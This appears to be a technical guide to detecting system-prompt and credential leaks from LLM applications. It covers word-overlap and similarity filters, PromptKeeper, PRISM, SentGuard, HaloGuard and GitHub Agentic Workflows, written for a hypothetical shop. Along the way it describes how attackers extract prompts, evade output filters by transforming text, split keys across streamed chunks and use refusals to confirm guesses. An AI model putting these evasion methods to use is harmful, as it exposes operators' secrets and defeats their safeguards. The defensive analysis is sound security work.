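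The shop's ruleset checks order lookups for planted instructions and starts to withhold suspicious results after a trial. With Protect AI's classifier at a threshold of 0.5, the ruleset might withhold most lookups if they resemble the results in τ-bench. The shop can check this before the trial by running each candidate detector on a few thousand stored lookup results from ordinary orders. To measure recall, it could plant instructions in copies of the same results, in fields outsiders can write to, such as product names or delivery notes.

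## PromptKeeper: a statistical test for leaked instructions

A canary word reveals a leak only if the model repeats it, and GPT-3.5 usually left it out. A check can avoid this problem by comparing the response with the system prompt itself. For most applications, a leak would also mainly expose the instructions. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, tested 1,200 public applications on six commercial platforms and obtained the system prompts of 1,064. All of these prompts contained the application's working rules, but only 1.6% contained access secrets such as API keys, so a credential scanner would have missed nearly all of the leaks.

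### Shared words

The simplest comparison looks for runs of words that occur in both texts. Suppose the shop's system prompt contains the instruction "Never offer refunds above 200 euros without a manager". These nine words contain five runs of five:

- Never offer refunds above 200
- offer refunds above 200 euros
- refunds above 200 euros without
- above 200 euros without a
- 200 euros without a manager

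A reply that copies the instruction contains all five runs, so a filter that blocks on a single shared run would catch it. But the assistant might instead write "Refunds over 200 euros need a manager's approval", which tells the customer the same rule. The longest run this reply shares with the instruction is "200 euros", so it contains none of the five and the filter lets it through.

Shortening the runs to two words would catch the paraphrase, but it would also block a reply that gives the price of a coat as 200 euros. Even five-word runs cause false alarms on harmless instructions, such as the one not to give legal advice. The filter can't distinguish secret instructions from harmless ones, so the developer should list the secret ones and compare replies only with those.

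Two texts on the same subject also share wording by coincidence. *Counterfactual Likelihood Tests for Indirect Influence in Private Reasoning Channels* (2026) describes a different setting, in which two model roles work on the same problem and one has private reasoning. A search for shared four-word runs found 84% leakage even with the private reasoning masked. Most of the matches were legitimate, because both roles used the same formulas, terms and answer options. Ignoring runs that had already appeared in the prompt or in public messages lowered the figure to 54%, only 10 points below the figure without masking. The shop could similarly ignore runs that also appear on its public help pages, but it should expect some false alarms to remain.

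The five-word filter comes from *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito, 2023), which tested it as a possible defence. The filter returned an empty string if a response shared any five-word run with the system prompt. Against attacks that relied on verbatim copies, it reduced the success rate to 0% on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a version of Vicuna, an open model.

The researchers then changed the attacks so that the model transformed its output in a way the attacker could reverse. They counted an attack as successful if it recovered at least 90% of the prompt. With the filter on, the success rate averaged about 0% on the small Alpaca-7B, 35% on a 33-billion-parameter Vicuna and 72% on Llama 2 70B, because the larger models were better at following the request. Zhang and colleagues concluded that filtering would probably become less effective as models improved.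 Current models are far more capable, although the newest ones in the audit by Zoppi Serpa and colleagues also resisted attempts to extract a secret.

Researchers still use the filter as a baseline. *PSM* (2025) notes that it fails when the model paraphrases or translates the system prompt. *Black-Box Skill Stealing Attack from Proprietary LLM Agents* (2026) found the same problem with the instruction files that companies write for their agents. It proposes combining word overlap with a language model's estimate of how much of the protected meaning a response reveals. That should catch the paraphrased refund rule, but it adds a model call to each reply, and the reply might manipulate the model that scores it.

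### Similarity scores

A check can also measure how similar two texts are instead of looking for exact runs. Guardrails AI's *Detect System Prompt Leakage* (2026) describes one that scores the response from 0 to 100 and by default treats anything above 40 as a leak. In the company's example, the system prompt is "You are a helpful assistant." The response "Here is some safe output." passes, and "I am a helpful assistant." fails. The failing response is nearly identical to the prompt, and Guardrails AI presents the failure as a correct detection. In a real application it would be a false positive, because almost any assistant might introduce itself this way, whatever its system prompt.

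The check uses RapidFuzz, an open-source text-matching library. Its basic score is twice the number of characters that two texts share in the same order, as a percentage of their combined length. If the check uses this formula, "I am a helpful assistant." scores 87. "Here is some safe output." is unrelated to the system prompt but scores 38, just below the threshold.

The same formula would miss real leaks from a long system prompt. If the shop's prompt has 3,000 characters and a reply consists only of the 53-character refund instruction, the score is 100 × 2 × 53 / 3,053, or about 3.5, even though the reply is a verbatim leak. Comparing each sentence of the reply with each sensitive instruction would solve this. The developer also has to choose an action, because the default, `noop`, does nothing when the check fires.

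Neither method deals well with paraphrases. An embedding model, like the one in Vigil's similarity scanner, turns texts into vectors and should place the refund rule and its paraphrase close together. But it may also place a harmless reply about refunds close to them, because the subject is the same.

In *PromptKeeper*, Jiang, Jin and He (2024) used an OpenAI embedding model to compare system prompts with the responses of Llama 3.1 8B, on a scale where 100 means the two embeddings point in the same direction. When attackers asked for the system prompt, the responses averaged 91. When the researchers removed the system prompt and repeated the requests, the responses still averaged 73, although the model had nothing to leak. A threshold for detecting leaks has to fit in the small gap between these averages, and individual responses vary widely around them.

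The choice of embedding model also affects which leaks an output check catches. Jiang and colleagues built another check on a different model, trained mainly on English. The check missed leaks in other languages because the model gave a translated prompt an embedding far from the original's.

### How PromptKeeper tests a response

PromptKeeper uses the probabilities that the model assigned to the tokens as it wrote them, rather than comparing the wording of the two texts. Jiang and colleagues published it in the Findings of the EMNLP language-processing conference in November 2025.

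Let p be the system prompt, q the customer's message and r₁ to rₙ the tokens of the response. The mean log-likelihood is

M = (1/n) Σ log P(rᵢ | p, q, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁)

where the sum runs over all n tokens. If a response has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, their natural logarithms are −0.11, −0.22 and −0.69, and M is −0.34. The closer M is to zero, the more predictable the response was to the model. A model that is copying a text has little doubt about the next word, while an ordinary answer could continue in many ways. This is probably why M can help detect leaks.

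The developer needs to know what values of M to expect with and without a leak, so PromptKeeper builds two reference distributions before the application goes live:

1. For responses without a leak, the developer removes the system prompt and asks the model for a number of short example questions. The model can't leak a prompt it has not received.
2. For leaks, the developer restores the system prompt and sends a request intended to make the model repeat it in several languages.

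The developer calculates M for each response and fits a normal distribution (bell curve) to each set. Reading some of the supposed leaks first would be sensible, because the model might have misunderstood the request and leaked nothing.

When a real response arrives, PromptKeeper calculates its M and divides the height of the leak curve at that point by the height of the no-leak curve:

Λ = g_leak(M) / g_clean(M)

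This is a likelihood ratio. A high value means that M is more typical of leaks, and the check flags the response unless Λ is below a cut-off c. The developer sets c through a tolerance, α, which is the share of leaks that may pass:

P(Λ < c, given a leak) = α

For example, suppose M averages −0.4 for leaks and −0.7 for harmless responses, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for both. A response with an M of −0.45 has a Λ of about 20, and one with an M of −0.7 has a Λ of about 0.01. Because the two curves have the same width, the cut-off on Λ is equivalent to a cut-off on M:

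| Tolerance α | Response passes if M is below | Leaks missed | Harmless responses flagged |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.01 | −0.63 | 1% | 25% |
| 0.05 | −0.56 | 5% | 9% |
| 0.50 | −0.40 | 50% | 0.1% |

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, guarantees that no other test based on M would flag fewer harmless responses at the same α, but only if the two curves are accurate. If real leaks differ from the ones the developer used for the leak curve, the share of leaks missed may be far from α.

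PromptKeeper's null hypothesis, the assumption it starts from, is that a leak exists, whereas most detectors start by assuming that a text is harmless. A "false positive" in the paper is therefore a missed leak, though the paper inconsistently defines a true positive as a correctly detected leak. Because the test starts by assuming a leak, lowering α increases false alarms instead of reducing them.

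PromptKeeper defines a leak as any statistical dependence between the response and the system prompt. By that definition, every useful reply leaks, because the purpose of a system prompt is to change the replies. If a customer asks for a refund of 300 euros and the assistant says that a manager must approve it, the assistant has revealed a rule in its system prompt by following it. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that zero leakage isn't a practical goal and use it only as a reference point.

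Neither reference curve describes the shop's ordinary replies, which the model writes with the system prompt in place but without reciting it. The no-leak curve comes from responses written without a system prompt, and the leak curve comes from responses meant to recite the prompt.

### Tests on 79 real prompts

Jiang and colleagues tested PromptKeeper on 79 English system prompts from OpenAI's GPT Store, using Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B with α set to 0.05. They used 16 adversarial queries designed to extract the prompt, and also tested whether an attacker could reconstruct it from answers to ordinary questions, such as what the assistant can help with.

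The table gives BLEU scores, which measure, on a scale from 0 to 100, how much of the phrasing matches the original. The scores compare the system prompt with the response for adversarial queries and with the attacker's reconstruction for ordinary queries.

| Defence | Llama, adversarial | Mistral, adversarial | Llama, ordinary | Mistral, ordinary |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 31.0 | 30.7 | 5.4 | 8.0 |
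| Another model rewrites suspicious requests | 23.0 | 25.3 | 5.5 | 5.3 |
| Added instruction not to disclose | 31.9 | 29.2 | 4.5 | 6.9 |
| Embedding similarity | 8.1 | 9.8 | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| PromptKeeper | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 5.3 |
| No system prompt | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.9 | 1.8 |

The last row shows the score when the model has nothing to leak. Against adversarial queries, PromptKeeper came close to that score on both models and did much better than embedding similarity. The added instruction made almost no difference. This fits Yang and colleagues' finding that about 52% of the deployed applications that leaked already had such an instruction.

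The paper gives an average BLEU score of 1.2 with a spread of 4.9. Since BLEU can't go below zero, most responses probably scored close to zero while a few copied a good deal. The test may favour PromptKeeper somewhat, because 6 of the 16 adversarial queries resemble the request used to build the leak curve.

The results for ordinary queries are weaker. On Mistral, PromptKeeper lowered the score from 8.0 to 5.3, less than half the way to the 1.8 an attacker scores when there is no system prompt. Rewriting requests did equally well. Each answer about what the assistant does may reveal very little, but an attacker can combine many of them, and PromptKeeper tests each response separately.

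### The cost in following the prompt

A defence could stop every leak by ignoring the system prompt, so evaluations have to weigh protection against how well the assistant still does its job. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4 rate how closely responses followed the system prompt. They conclude that PromptKeeper balances the two well, but show the ratings only in a plot.

Yang and colleagues later tested PromptKeeper independently, using its official code and default settings. They used 50 system prompts, about 5,000 harmless queries and 200 attacks per model. GPT-4.1 rated how useful the responses to harmless queries were and how much of the system prompt the attacks revealed, each on a scale of 1 to 10. The table compares PromptKeeper with a simple instruction not to disclose the prompt.

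| Model | Usefulness, instruction only | Usefulness, PromptKeeper | Leakage, instruction only | Leakage, PromptKeeper |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 2 7B | 7.29 | 3.99 | 4.73 | 2.58 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.64 | 5.57 | 6.14 | 5.85 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.64 | 4.45 | 5.76 | 2.53 |

Usefulness fell by two to three points on all three models. Yang and colleagues attribute this to false alarms. Their harmless queries were open-ended, so the likelihood of the responses varied more than PromptKeeper assumes. In the numerical example above, the test flags 9% of harmless responses at an α of 0.05. If the real harmless responses had a standard deviation of 0.2 instead of 0.1, the same cut-off would flag 25%.

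The most surprising result is that PromptKeeper hardly reduced leakage on Llama 3.1 8B, although it had almost eliminated copied phrasing on the same model in the original study. The attacks may explain part of the difference, since Yang and colleagues included attacks collected from online communities and attacks generated by an optimisation program. They also used different system prompts and a different measure of leakage. They do not explain why Llama 3.1 did so much worse than the other two models.

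Yang and colleagues also tested their own defence, AREA, which had a usefulness of 7.13 and a leakage of 1.40 on Llama 3.1 8B. AREA adds a short trained sequence to the model's input to direct its attention to the instruction not to disclose the prompt, but it does not check the output. The developer has to train a new sequence for each system prompt and needs access to the model's weights.

PromptKeeper did better in a third test, in which Nayan and colleagues measured leakage on four other small models, using attacks that adapt to earlier responses. The similarity in meaning between the real system prompt and the attacker's version was between 0.33 and 0.63 with a filter that removes copied text, and between 0.01 and 0.22 with PromptKeeper. Their own detector, AdvGuard, reads only the requests and did about as well as PromptKeeper (0.02 to 0.25).

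This comparison measures only leakage, so it doesn't show how many harmless responses PromptKeeper flagged. A check that flagged every response would score very well, because PromptKeeper replaces each flagged response with one written without the real system prompt.

### Why a refusal can confirm a guess

Refusing to answer after detecting a leak can itself reveal information. Suppose an attacker can get the shop's assistant to state various refund limits. If the check blocks a reply only when the stated limit is close to the real one, the attacker learns the limit from the block. Redaction has the same weakness, because the placeholder shows which guess was right.

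Jiang and colleagues showed this with an email assistant whose system prompt set a limit of 100 words. They changed PromptKeeper to return nothing when it detected a leak. The assistant repeated guesses far from 100 but gave no response to those near it, and changing α did not help.

How much this matters depends on the number of possible answers. If the refund limit is a multiple of 10 euros up to 1,000, there are only 100 possibilities. A random key of 16 letters and digits has about 5 × 10²⁸ possibilities, so an attacker can't realistically guess it. The shop can keep blocking replies that contain its own keys, but it should be more careful about refusing when a reply mentions a price limit or a short code.

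PromptKeeper replaces a flagged response instead of refusing to answer. It asks the model to answer the same message again with a dummy system prompt, which has the same length and language as the real one but contains only general instructions that the model would follow anyway. Because the model no longer has the real limit, it responds to a correct guess as it would to any other. In the demonstration, the assistant repeated every guess, including those near 100.

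To make the dummy prompt, the developer asks the model to draft a system prompt for a general chatbot and then adjusts the length by hand. The dummy prompt is meant to make the final reply look the same whether or not the first one leaked instructions. That may be difficult for an assistant with a distinctive style, because a general reply could stand out. Writing a second response also takes time, and the delay might be noticeable.

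A false positive does a different kind of harm here than with blocking, because the customer gets an answer from a model that has not received the shop's rules. That model might promise a refund of 300 euros without mentioning a manager. If the check flagged 9% of harmless replies, about 900 in 10,000 customers would get an answer written without the rules. The shop should log each replacement, because neither the customers nor the staff could easily tell that it had happened.

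### Token probabilities and changing prompts

PromptKeeper needs the probability of each token in the response. A developer who runs an open model can obtain these during generation, so the test itself needs no additional model call. The test can also run on a streamed response. But companies that offer closed models often provide limited or no information about these probabilities. Jiang and colleagues suggest estimating the missing values with another model or using the few probabilities that some providers supply, but they leave both ideas to future work. They also expect the method to work on larger models, though they tested only the two small ones.

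The probabilities can also help attackers. In *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026) tested small models with four-digit PINs and found that a secret in the system prompt left statistical traces in unrelated output. Text filters did not remove these traces, and an observer with the model's weights could use them to identify the secret.

The reference curves are also specific to one system prompt. If the application inserts a customer's name, order details or help-page passages into the prompt, the developer would have to build new curves for each request. Jiang and colleagues suggest two workarounds. An application with a few fixed templates, such as one for technical support and one for billing, can store a pair of curves for each. For prompts that change more freely, a smaller model could estimate the likelihoods, but nobody has yet shown that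 its estimates would be good enough for the test.

The shop could keep its system prompt fixed and supply order details separately, for example as tool results. The curves would then remain usable, but there may be more false alarms. When the assistant copies a tracking number or quotes a help page, each token is highly predictable, much as when it copies its instructions. PromptKeeper's test uses only the average likelihood, so it can't distinguish this harmless copying from a leak.

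PromptKeeper is therefore a poor fit for the shop, especially if the shop uses a closed model. Comparing each sentence of a reply with a short list of sensitive instructions takes less computation and works with any model. This comparison will miss many paraphrases, which is another reason to follow OWASP's advice and not treat the system prompt as a secret.

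## PRISM and SentGuard: checking a response while it is being written

Most of the checks so far read a finished reply. But many chat applications stream their replies, showing the text while the model is still writing it. By the time a check on the finished text finds a key, the customer has already seen it.

By default, OpenAI's interface returns a whole reply at once. With streaming on, it sends the reply in pieces as small as a single word. OpenAI warns that partial text is harder to moderate, and its own moderation scores arrive only after the full output. When streaming, the OpenAI Guardrails library shows text immediately while the output checks run. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* says that violating text may appear briefly before a check catches it. Brief exposure may be tolerable for an insult, but a customer can copy a leaked key in a second or two.

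### A key split across two chunks

Suppose the shop's check looks for 16 letters and digits in a row, and the reply arrives in two chunks:

| Chunk | Text | Longest run of letters and digits | Match? |
|---|---|---:|---|
| 1 | `Use k7Qm2vX9` | 8 | No |
| 2 | `tLp4RzW8 to connect.` | 8 | No |

Neither chunk matches, so the customer receives the whole key. Agents on Amazon Bedrock apply their guardrail every 50 characters by default, according to AWS's *StreamingConfigurations*. If a check read each piece separately, a 16-character key would span two pieces at 15 of the 50 possible starting positions, or 30% of the time.

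The application can avoid this by scanning the new text together with the old and holding back the last few characters. Suppose the key has L characters and starts at position i, and the application always holds back the last h characters. It releases the key's first character once i + h characters have arrived. The key's last character is at position i + L − 1. For the check to see the whole key before any of it goes out, i + h must be at least i + L − 1, so

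h ≥ L − 1

For a 16-character key, the application must hold back 15 characters. At 50 tokens per second and about four characters per token, that delays the text by less than 0.1 seconds.

A rule that also requires a label, such as "password is", doesn't need a longer delay. Only the value is secret, so the application can release the label as long as it keeps a copy to scan. If a pattern matches values of 16 characters or more, the minimum length sets the delay, because once 16 characters have matched, the application can withhold everything up to the end of the value.

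*ADR-088*, a design document for the open-source content management system TYPO3, describes a buffer of this kind that holds back 128 bytes. Each time a chunk arrives, the software redacts the complete original text again. It never scans text that it has already redacted, because a placeholder such as `sk-***` would stop the pattern from matching the rest of a split key, which would then get through.

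An application that knows the exact string doesn't need a fixed delay. Louis Abraham describes a method that holds back only the characters that could still be the start of a match. If the string starts with "k7Q" and the text so far ends in those characters, the application holds back those three. Most ordinary prose passes with no delay. This method would work for the shop's canary word, but keys that the shop stores only as hashes need the fixed delay of 15 characters, because the application can't check part of a key against a hash.

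NeMo Guardrails uses larger chunks. According to NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*, each check covers 200 new tokens plus the last 50 of the previous chunk. By default, the customer receives each chunk before the check runs. The developer can set `stream_first: False` to check each chunk first, but a key split across two chunks can still leak in part, because the customer receives the first part before the overlap lets the next check cover the whole key. If that part contains 14 of the 16 characters, only 62², or 3,844, possibilities remain.

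Checking first also means the customer sees nothing until 200 tokens are ready, which takes four seconds at 50 tokens per second. A shorter reply would not stream at all. In streaming mode, the library runs only the first action in each output flow, so if a developer has put another action before the check, the library skips the check without warning.

Amazon Bedrock has the safer default, a synchronous mode. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* explains that this mode scans buffered chunks before releasing them, which adds some delay.

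A short buffer works for keys because they have a known minimum length, unlike paraphrased refund rules or replies that follow planted instructions. PromptKeeper's test can run on a streamed reply, but with the drawbacks described in the previous section.

### How PRISM scores each token

*PRISM* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, May 2026) tries to detect a leak from the way the model is writing. It is designed for pipelines in which several models, called agents, work on a task in turn and share notes. One agent might read a configuration file to fix a bug and copy a key from it into the notes, where every later agent can repeat it. If three later agents each have an independent 10% chance of repeating the key, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. PRISM therefore checks each agent's output before it enters the shared notes.

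For every token, PRISM calculates 16 signals. These are six of them, with the weights it learned in training:

| Signal | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---:|
| Next-token entropy | How widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens | 0.554 (for low entropy) |
| Three-word overlap | Share of three-word runs in the output that also occur in the source material | 0 |
| Repetition | Whether the next token is one of the last five | 0.210 |
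| Identifier pattern | Email addresses, UUIDs, IP addresses and similar strings | 0.883 |
| Long digit run | Eight or more digits in a row | 0 |
| Credential pattern | Key formats and credential words | 0.158 |

Next-token entropy differs from the entropy that credential scanners use, which measures the variety of characters in a string. If P(v) is the probability the model gives to token v, and the vocabulary has V tokens, the signal is

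H = −Σ P(v) log P(v) / log V

The entropy is 0 if the model puts all its probability on one token and 1 if every token is equally likely. If a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens splits its probability equally between four of them, the entropy is 0.13. When a model copies a key, it should put nearly all its probability on one token at each step, so the entropy should fall before the key is complete.

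The other signals include the combined probability of the three most likely tokens (part of a signal with a weight of 0.778), whether the agent has used a tool (0.274) and whether the risk has been rising (0.188). Seven signals received a weight of zero, including both signals based on the model's internal activity. Tapwal and colleagues attribute the zero weights to a lack of variation in the training data. Removing all seven signals did not change the results.

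PRISM multiplies each signal by its weight, adds the results and converts the total to a risk between 0 and 1:

r = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·f + b))

Here w·f is the weighted sum of the signals and b is −2.195. In training, the researchers measured each signal in standard deviations from its average, so a token with average signals has a risk of 0.10. If the identifier pattern and the probability concentration are one standard deviation above average, the risk is 0.37. If low entropy, tool use and the probability of credential-like tokens are also one standard deviation above, it is 0.63.

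Below 0.30 (the green zone), PRISM passes the token on. From 0.30 up to 0.60 (the yellow zone), it replaces the token with `[MASK]` and lets the model continue. At 0.60 or above (the red zone), it writes `[REDACTED]` and stops the agent. A final check compares eight-character runs in the output with hashes of runs from known secrets, but it caught nothing extra in the tests.

Entropy is a weak signal by itself. In the training data, outputs with a leak had an average entropy of 0.094 and clean outputs 0.183, each with a standard deviation of 0.14, so the two groups overlap heavily. The paper proves that a model can't reliably copy a secret without low entropy. But low entropy doesn't always mean a leak, because harmless copying also lowers it, which is a problem for PromptKeeper too.

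### What the PRISM experiments measured

Tapwal and colleagues trained PRISM on 195 tasks with healthcare secrets, then tested it on 2,000 tasks with 40 secrets from a simulated payment company. Four small models worked in sequence, as planner, researcher, coder and executor. Without a defence, the models leaked a secret in 71.2% of tasks. The rate was almost as high for ordinary requests (70.4%) as for explicit attempts to extract a secret (73.5%).

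| Defence | Tasks that leaked | Share of leaking tasks stopped |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 71.2% | – |
| Presidio | 65.8% | 8% |
| TruffleHog | 64.2% | 10% |
| Simple rules | 63.1% | 11% |
| Language model as judge | 63.1% | 11% |
| Instruction not to disclose | 49.3% | 31% |
| detect-secrets, a credential scanner | 43.3% | 39% |
| Decision-tree classifier | 19.2% | 73% |
| Model that labels each token of the finished text | 15.0% | 79% |
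| PRISM | 0.0% | 100% |

The last column follows from the leak rates. The paper reports a recall of only 71.2% for PRISM, which is hard to reconcile with zero leaks. The researchers probably divided by all 2,000 tasks instead of the 1,424 that leaked, because the reported recall for almost every defence equals the drop in the leak rate in percentage points.

The comparison omits an obvious baseline, which is to search the final output for the exact text of the 40 secrets and remove any matches. The researchers used the same search to identify leaks, so this baseline would also have scored 0.0%. PRISM could be more useful for secrets that nobody has registered, and there is some evidence that it can find them, because the training and test secrets were different. But the test counted only complete secrets, so an output that revealed most of a key did not count as a leak.

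PRISM's false positive rate is less clear. The main results report no false positives for any defence, but 31% of clean tasks had risk scores between 0.65 and 0.75, in the red zone where PRISM is supposed to stop the agent. According to the paper, PRISM only sanitised these outputs, but that would still be a false positive. On a separate set of 200 tasks, PRISM's precision was 86%.

PRISM's effect on usefulness is also unclear because the reported figures conflict. Tapwal and colleagues report that 89.3% of tasks passed through unchanged. But 71.2% of tasks leaked without a defence, and PRISM must have changed something in each of them to bring the rate to zero, so at most 28.8% could have passed unchanged.

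In a smaller analysis, PRISM first fired on the planner in 18 of 25 stopped tasks, although the planner came first in the sequence and never retrieved a secret. The researchers see this as an early warning. It could also mean that PRISM reacts to the subject of the request, and so might stop an agent that has a legitimate reason to work on a configuration file.

Like PromptKeeper, the full version of PRISM needs token probabilities. A version that used only the text leaked in 1.4% of tasks on a set of 200, and its F1 score was slightly higher than the full version's (0.947 against 0.927). A version without the main text patterns leaked in at least 5.3% of tasks, so these patterns seem to prevent many of the leaks.

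In another test, the researchers reformatted the secrets in eight ways. PRISM still detected at least 95.9%, while detect-secrets fell from 98.6% to about 4% on two of the formats. PRISM's average risk score stayed between 0.749 and 0.751. This would be expected if the researchers changed the text after the model had written it, since the token probabilities would be the same. A test in which the model itself wrote the secret in another form would be more informative.

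PRISM added an average of 5.5 milliseconds per task, so speed is not an obstacle. But for the shop, an exact search for its own keys with a 15-character buffer is simpler and has a known error rate. The PRISM paper also warns that hashes, certificates and long numbers may trigger false alarms, so the shop would have to test PRISM on tracking numbers.

### How SentGuard checks each sentence

*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) checks a reply one sentence at a time. It looks for eight kinds of unsafe content, such as violence, self-harm and hate speech. No category covers API keys, system prompts or prompt injection, and account passwords appear only as an example of personal information. But the way it buffers text would work with other checks too.

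The application collects tokens until it reaches a punctuation mark, including a comma, so a "sentence" has only about ten tokens. SentGuard, a four-billion-parameter model, then reads the user's question and the whole reply so far and returns "safe", "uncertain" or "unsafe". Meanwhile, the main model writes the next sentence into a hidden buffer. The user sees each sentence only after it has passed SentGuard's check.

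A credential check would need a different way of splitting the text. SentGuard's splitter makes no exception for web addresses or code, so it would cut an access token at every full stop and could release the first part before the rest arrived. Splitting only at spaces would avoid this for most keys.

### When the check becomes the bottleneck

Let N be the number of tokens in the reply, M the number of sentences, D the time per check and v the model's speed in tokens per second. Yu and colleagues use an average reply of 160 tokens in 16 sentences and a check that takes 36 milliseconds.

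| Method | Total time | At 50 tokens/s | At 500 tokens/s |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| No check | N/v | 3.20 s | 0.32 s |
| One check at the end | N/v + D | 3.24 s | 0.36 s |
| Model waits while each sentence is checked | N/v + MD | 3.78 s | 0.90 s |
| Checks run while the model writes | N/v + (M − 1)Δ + D | 3.24 s | 0.60 s |

Δ is the part of each check that the writing of the next sentence does not cover:

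Δ = max(0, D − N/(Mv))

At 50 tokens per second, a ten-token sentence takes 200 milliseconds to write. The 36-millisecond check finishes before the next sentence is written, so Δ is zero and only the last check adds to the total. The parallel method takes exactly as long as checking once at the end, but the user sees the first words after about 0.24 seconds instead of 3.24.

At 500 tokens per second, the model writes a sentence in 20 milliseconds and then waits 16 milliseconds for the check. These waits add 0.24 seconds over 15 sentences, and the last check adds another 0.036 seconds. The check becomes the bottleneck above 10/0.036, or about 278 tokens per second. The total time is then MD + N/(Mv), so even an infinitely fast model would need 0.576 seconds to deliver the reply.

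These formulas also show which checks are too slow. The default model in OpenAI's injection check takes about 1.5 seconds per verdict. If the shop ran a judge that slow on every sentence, a 3.2-second reply would take about 24 seconds. Tapwal and colleagues measured about 4 milliseconds per output for TruffleHog. A check that fast would slow the model only if the model generated more than 2,500 tokens per second.

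The delay figures come from a simulation that assumes every check takes the same time. Checks might take longer on a busy server, particularly if many customers' sentences arrive together.

### Accuracy on partial and full replies

A partial reply may lack the words needed to judge whether it is safe. For example, "Your API key is" could be followed by a real key or a placeholder. *FreoStream* (2026) reports that guards which check each token without seeing the text that follows often block sensitive but harmless replies and become less reliable against attacks.

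Yu and colleagues measured how many unsafe replies SentGuard found within the first few sentences, and how many safe replies it wrongly flagged at any point. The last column gives SentGuard's F1 score when it checked only the complete reply.

| Test set | Found within 1 sentence | Within 2 | Within 6 | Safe replies flagged | F1, full reply |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BeaverTails | 76.3% | 83.5% | 93.2% | 7.9% | 81.2% |
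| Safe-RLHF | 96.4% | 98.3% | 99.7% | 15.2% | 92.5% |
| XSTest | 89.7% | 92.3% | 100% | 4.6% | 91.2% |
| WildGuardTest | 83.5% | 88.7% | 94.4% | 4.5% | 80.0% |
| StreamSafe | 54.6% | 89.8% | 99.8% | About 4.8% | 98.7% |
| Average | 80.1% | 90.5% | 97.4% | 7.4% | 88.7% |

The detection rates and F1 scores aren't directly comparable because F1 also counts false alarms. The partial-reply test also treated "uncertain" as unsafe, which catches more unsafe replies but also raises more false alarms. Still, SentGuard found most of the unsafe replies early. The low first figure for StreamSafe is expected because its replies include the model's reasoning and often become unsafe only later. The other four test sets are better evidence, since Yu and colleagues built StreamSafe and trained SentGuard on other parts of it.

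The final version, which was trained on partial replies, found 89% of the unsafe replies in WildGuardTest within two sentences, compared with 61% for a version trained only on complete replies. Some other guards, designed for complete replies, raised far more false alarms when given partial ones. On StreamSafe, for example, Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen flagged 45% of safe replies at some point.

Checking a reply repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm. If a reply were checked 16 times and each check had an independent false positive rate of 0.48%, 7.4% of safe replies would trigger at least one false alarm. A team that adopts sentence-by-sentence checking should therefore measure false alarms per reply, since the rate per check will be much lower.

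### What it costs to check every token

*HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, November 2026) describes a smaller guard, with 0.8 billion parameters, that scores every token. Like SentGuard, it looks for harmful content rather than credentials. It triggers if one token has a harm probability of at least 0.975, or if two consecutive tokens each have at least 0.70.

With 64 replies running at once on one H100, a high-end graphics card, the reported time is 0.37 milliseconds per token. This is the 23.7 milliseconds one step takes, divided by the 64 tokens it scores, one from each reply. The delay for a customer is longer, because a step takes 22.2 milliseconds even for a single reply.

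At 50 tokens per second, the main model takes 20 milliseconds per token, slightly less than the guard. With 64 replies at once, a 160-token reply would take about 3.81 seconds if the application waited for each score, compared with 3.24 seconds for SentGuard's method. At 500 tokens per second, the times would be about 3.79 and 0.32 seconds. Lenin and colleagues expect a standard optimisation to make single-reply steps much faster. The application could also send the guard several tokens at a time, because the guard can score them all in one pass.

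In a test on 12,347 replies, HaloGuard 2.0 missed 19.5% of harmful ones and flagged 14.3% of safe ones. After its first training phase, it was apparently classifying the prompt instead of the reply, as PRISM may have done when it stopped the planner. Other streaming checks may share this problem. The researchers tested that early version on 332 pairs of replies, each pair answering the same prompt, with one reply safe and the other turning harmful partway through. It flagged only the harmful reply in 13.9% of pairs, and both or neither in the rest. Further training on matched replies reduced the problem, but the released version gives up some detection of harm that begins mid-reply for better overall accuracy.

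*PGuard* (2026), also from November, calculates each score from the main model's internal activity in the same pass that predicts the next token, so it doesn't run a second model on every token. An application can then send only flagged text to a slower guard. PGuard needs access to the main model's internals, so it can't be used with a closed model.

Even a guard that scores every token may flag a response only after the user has received some harmful text. Lenin and colleagues therefore advise applications that can't tolerate any leak to hold back a short buffer. The shop could combine an exact search for its keys with a sentence buffer for its list of sensitive instructions. It could also turn streaming off, since at 50 tokens per second a customer would wait only about three seconds for a typical reply.

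## GitHub Agentic Workflows: a model that reviews output before it is published

GitHub, which hosts software projects, released GitHub Agentic Workflows as a preview in February 2026. The feature starts an AI agent automatically when something happens in a project, and holds back the agent's whole text while a second language model reviews it. A delay of a few seconds matters less here than in a customer chat, because nobody is waiting for an automated reply to a bug report.

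Suppose the shop publishes the code that business customers use to connect to its ordering system. The code is in a public repository (a project's files and their history), where anyone can open an issue, such as a bug report. A developer writes a file in plain English that tells the agent to answer new issues and suggest fixes. Settings at the top of the file specify what starts the workflow, what the agent may read and what it may publish.

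### From the agent's files to a public comment

GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes the main steps of a run:

1. The agent reads the issue and the code with read-only access. It can't post a comment or change the code, so it writes its proposals to files.
2. A redaction step searches the files for the secrets that the workflow uses and masks all but the first three characters of each.
3. A detection job downloads the files and reviews them. It has no write access either.
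4. If the review finds no threat, separate jobs with write access publish the proposals. The job that posts comments can't change code.

An attacker who takes control of the agent through an issue therefore can't publish anything directly. The developer can also limit the type and number of proposals, for example to one comment and no code changes.

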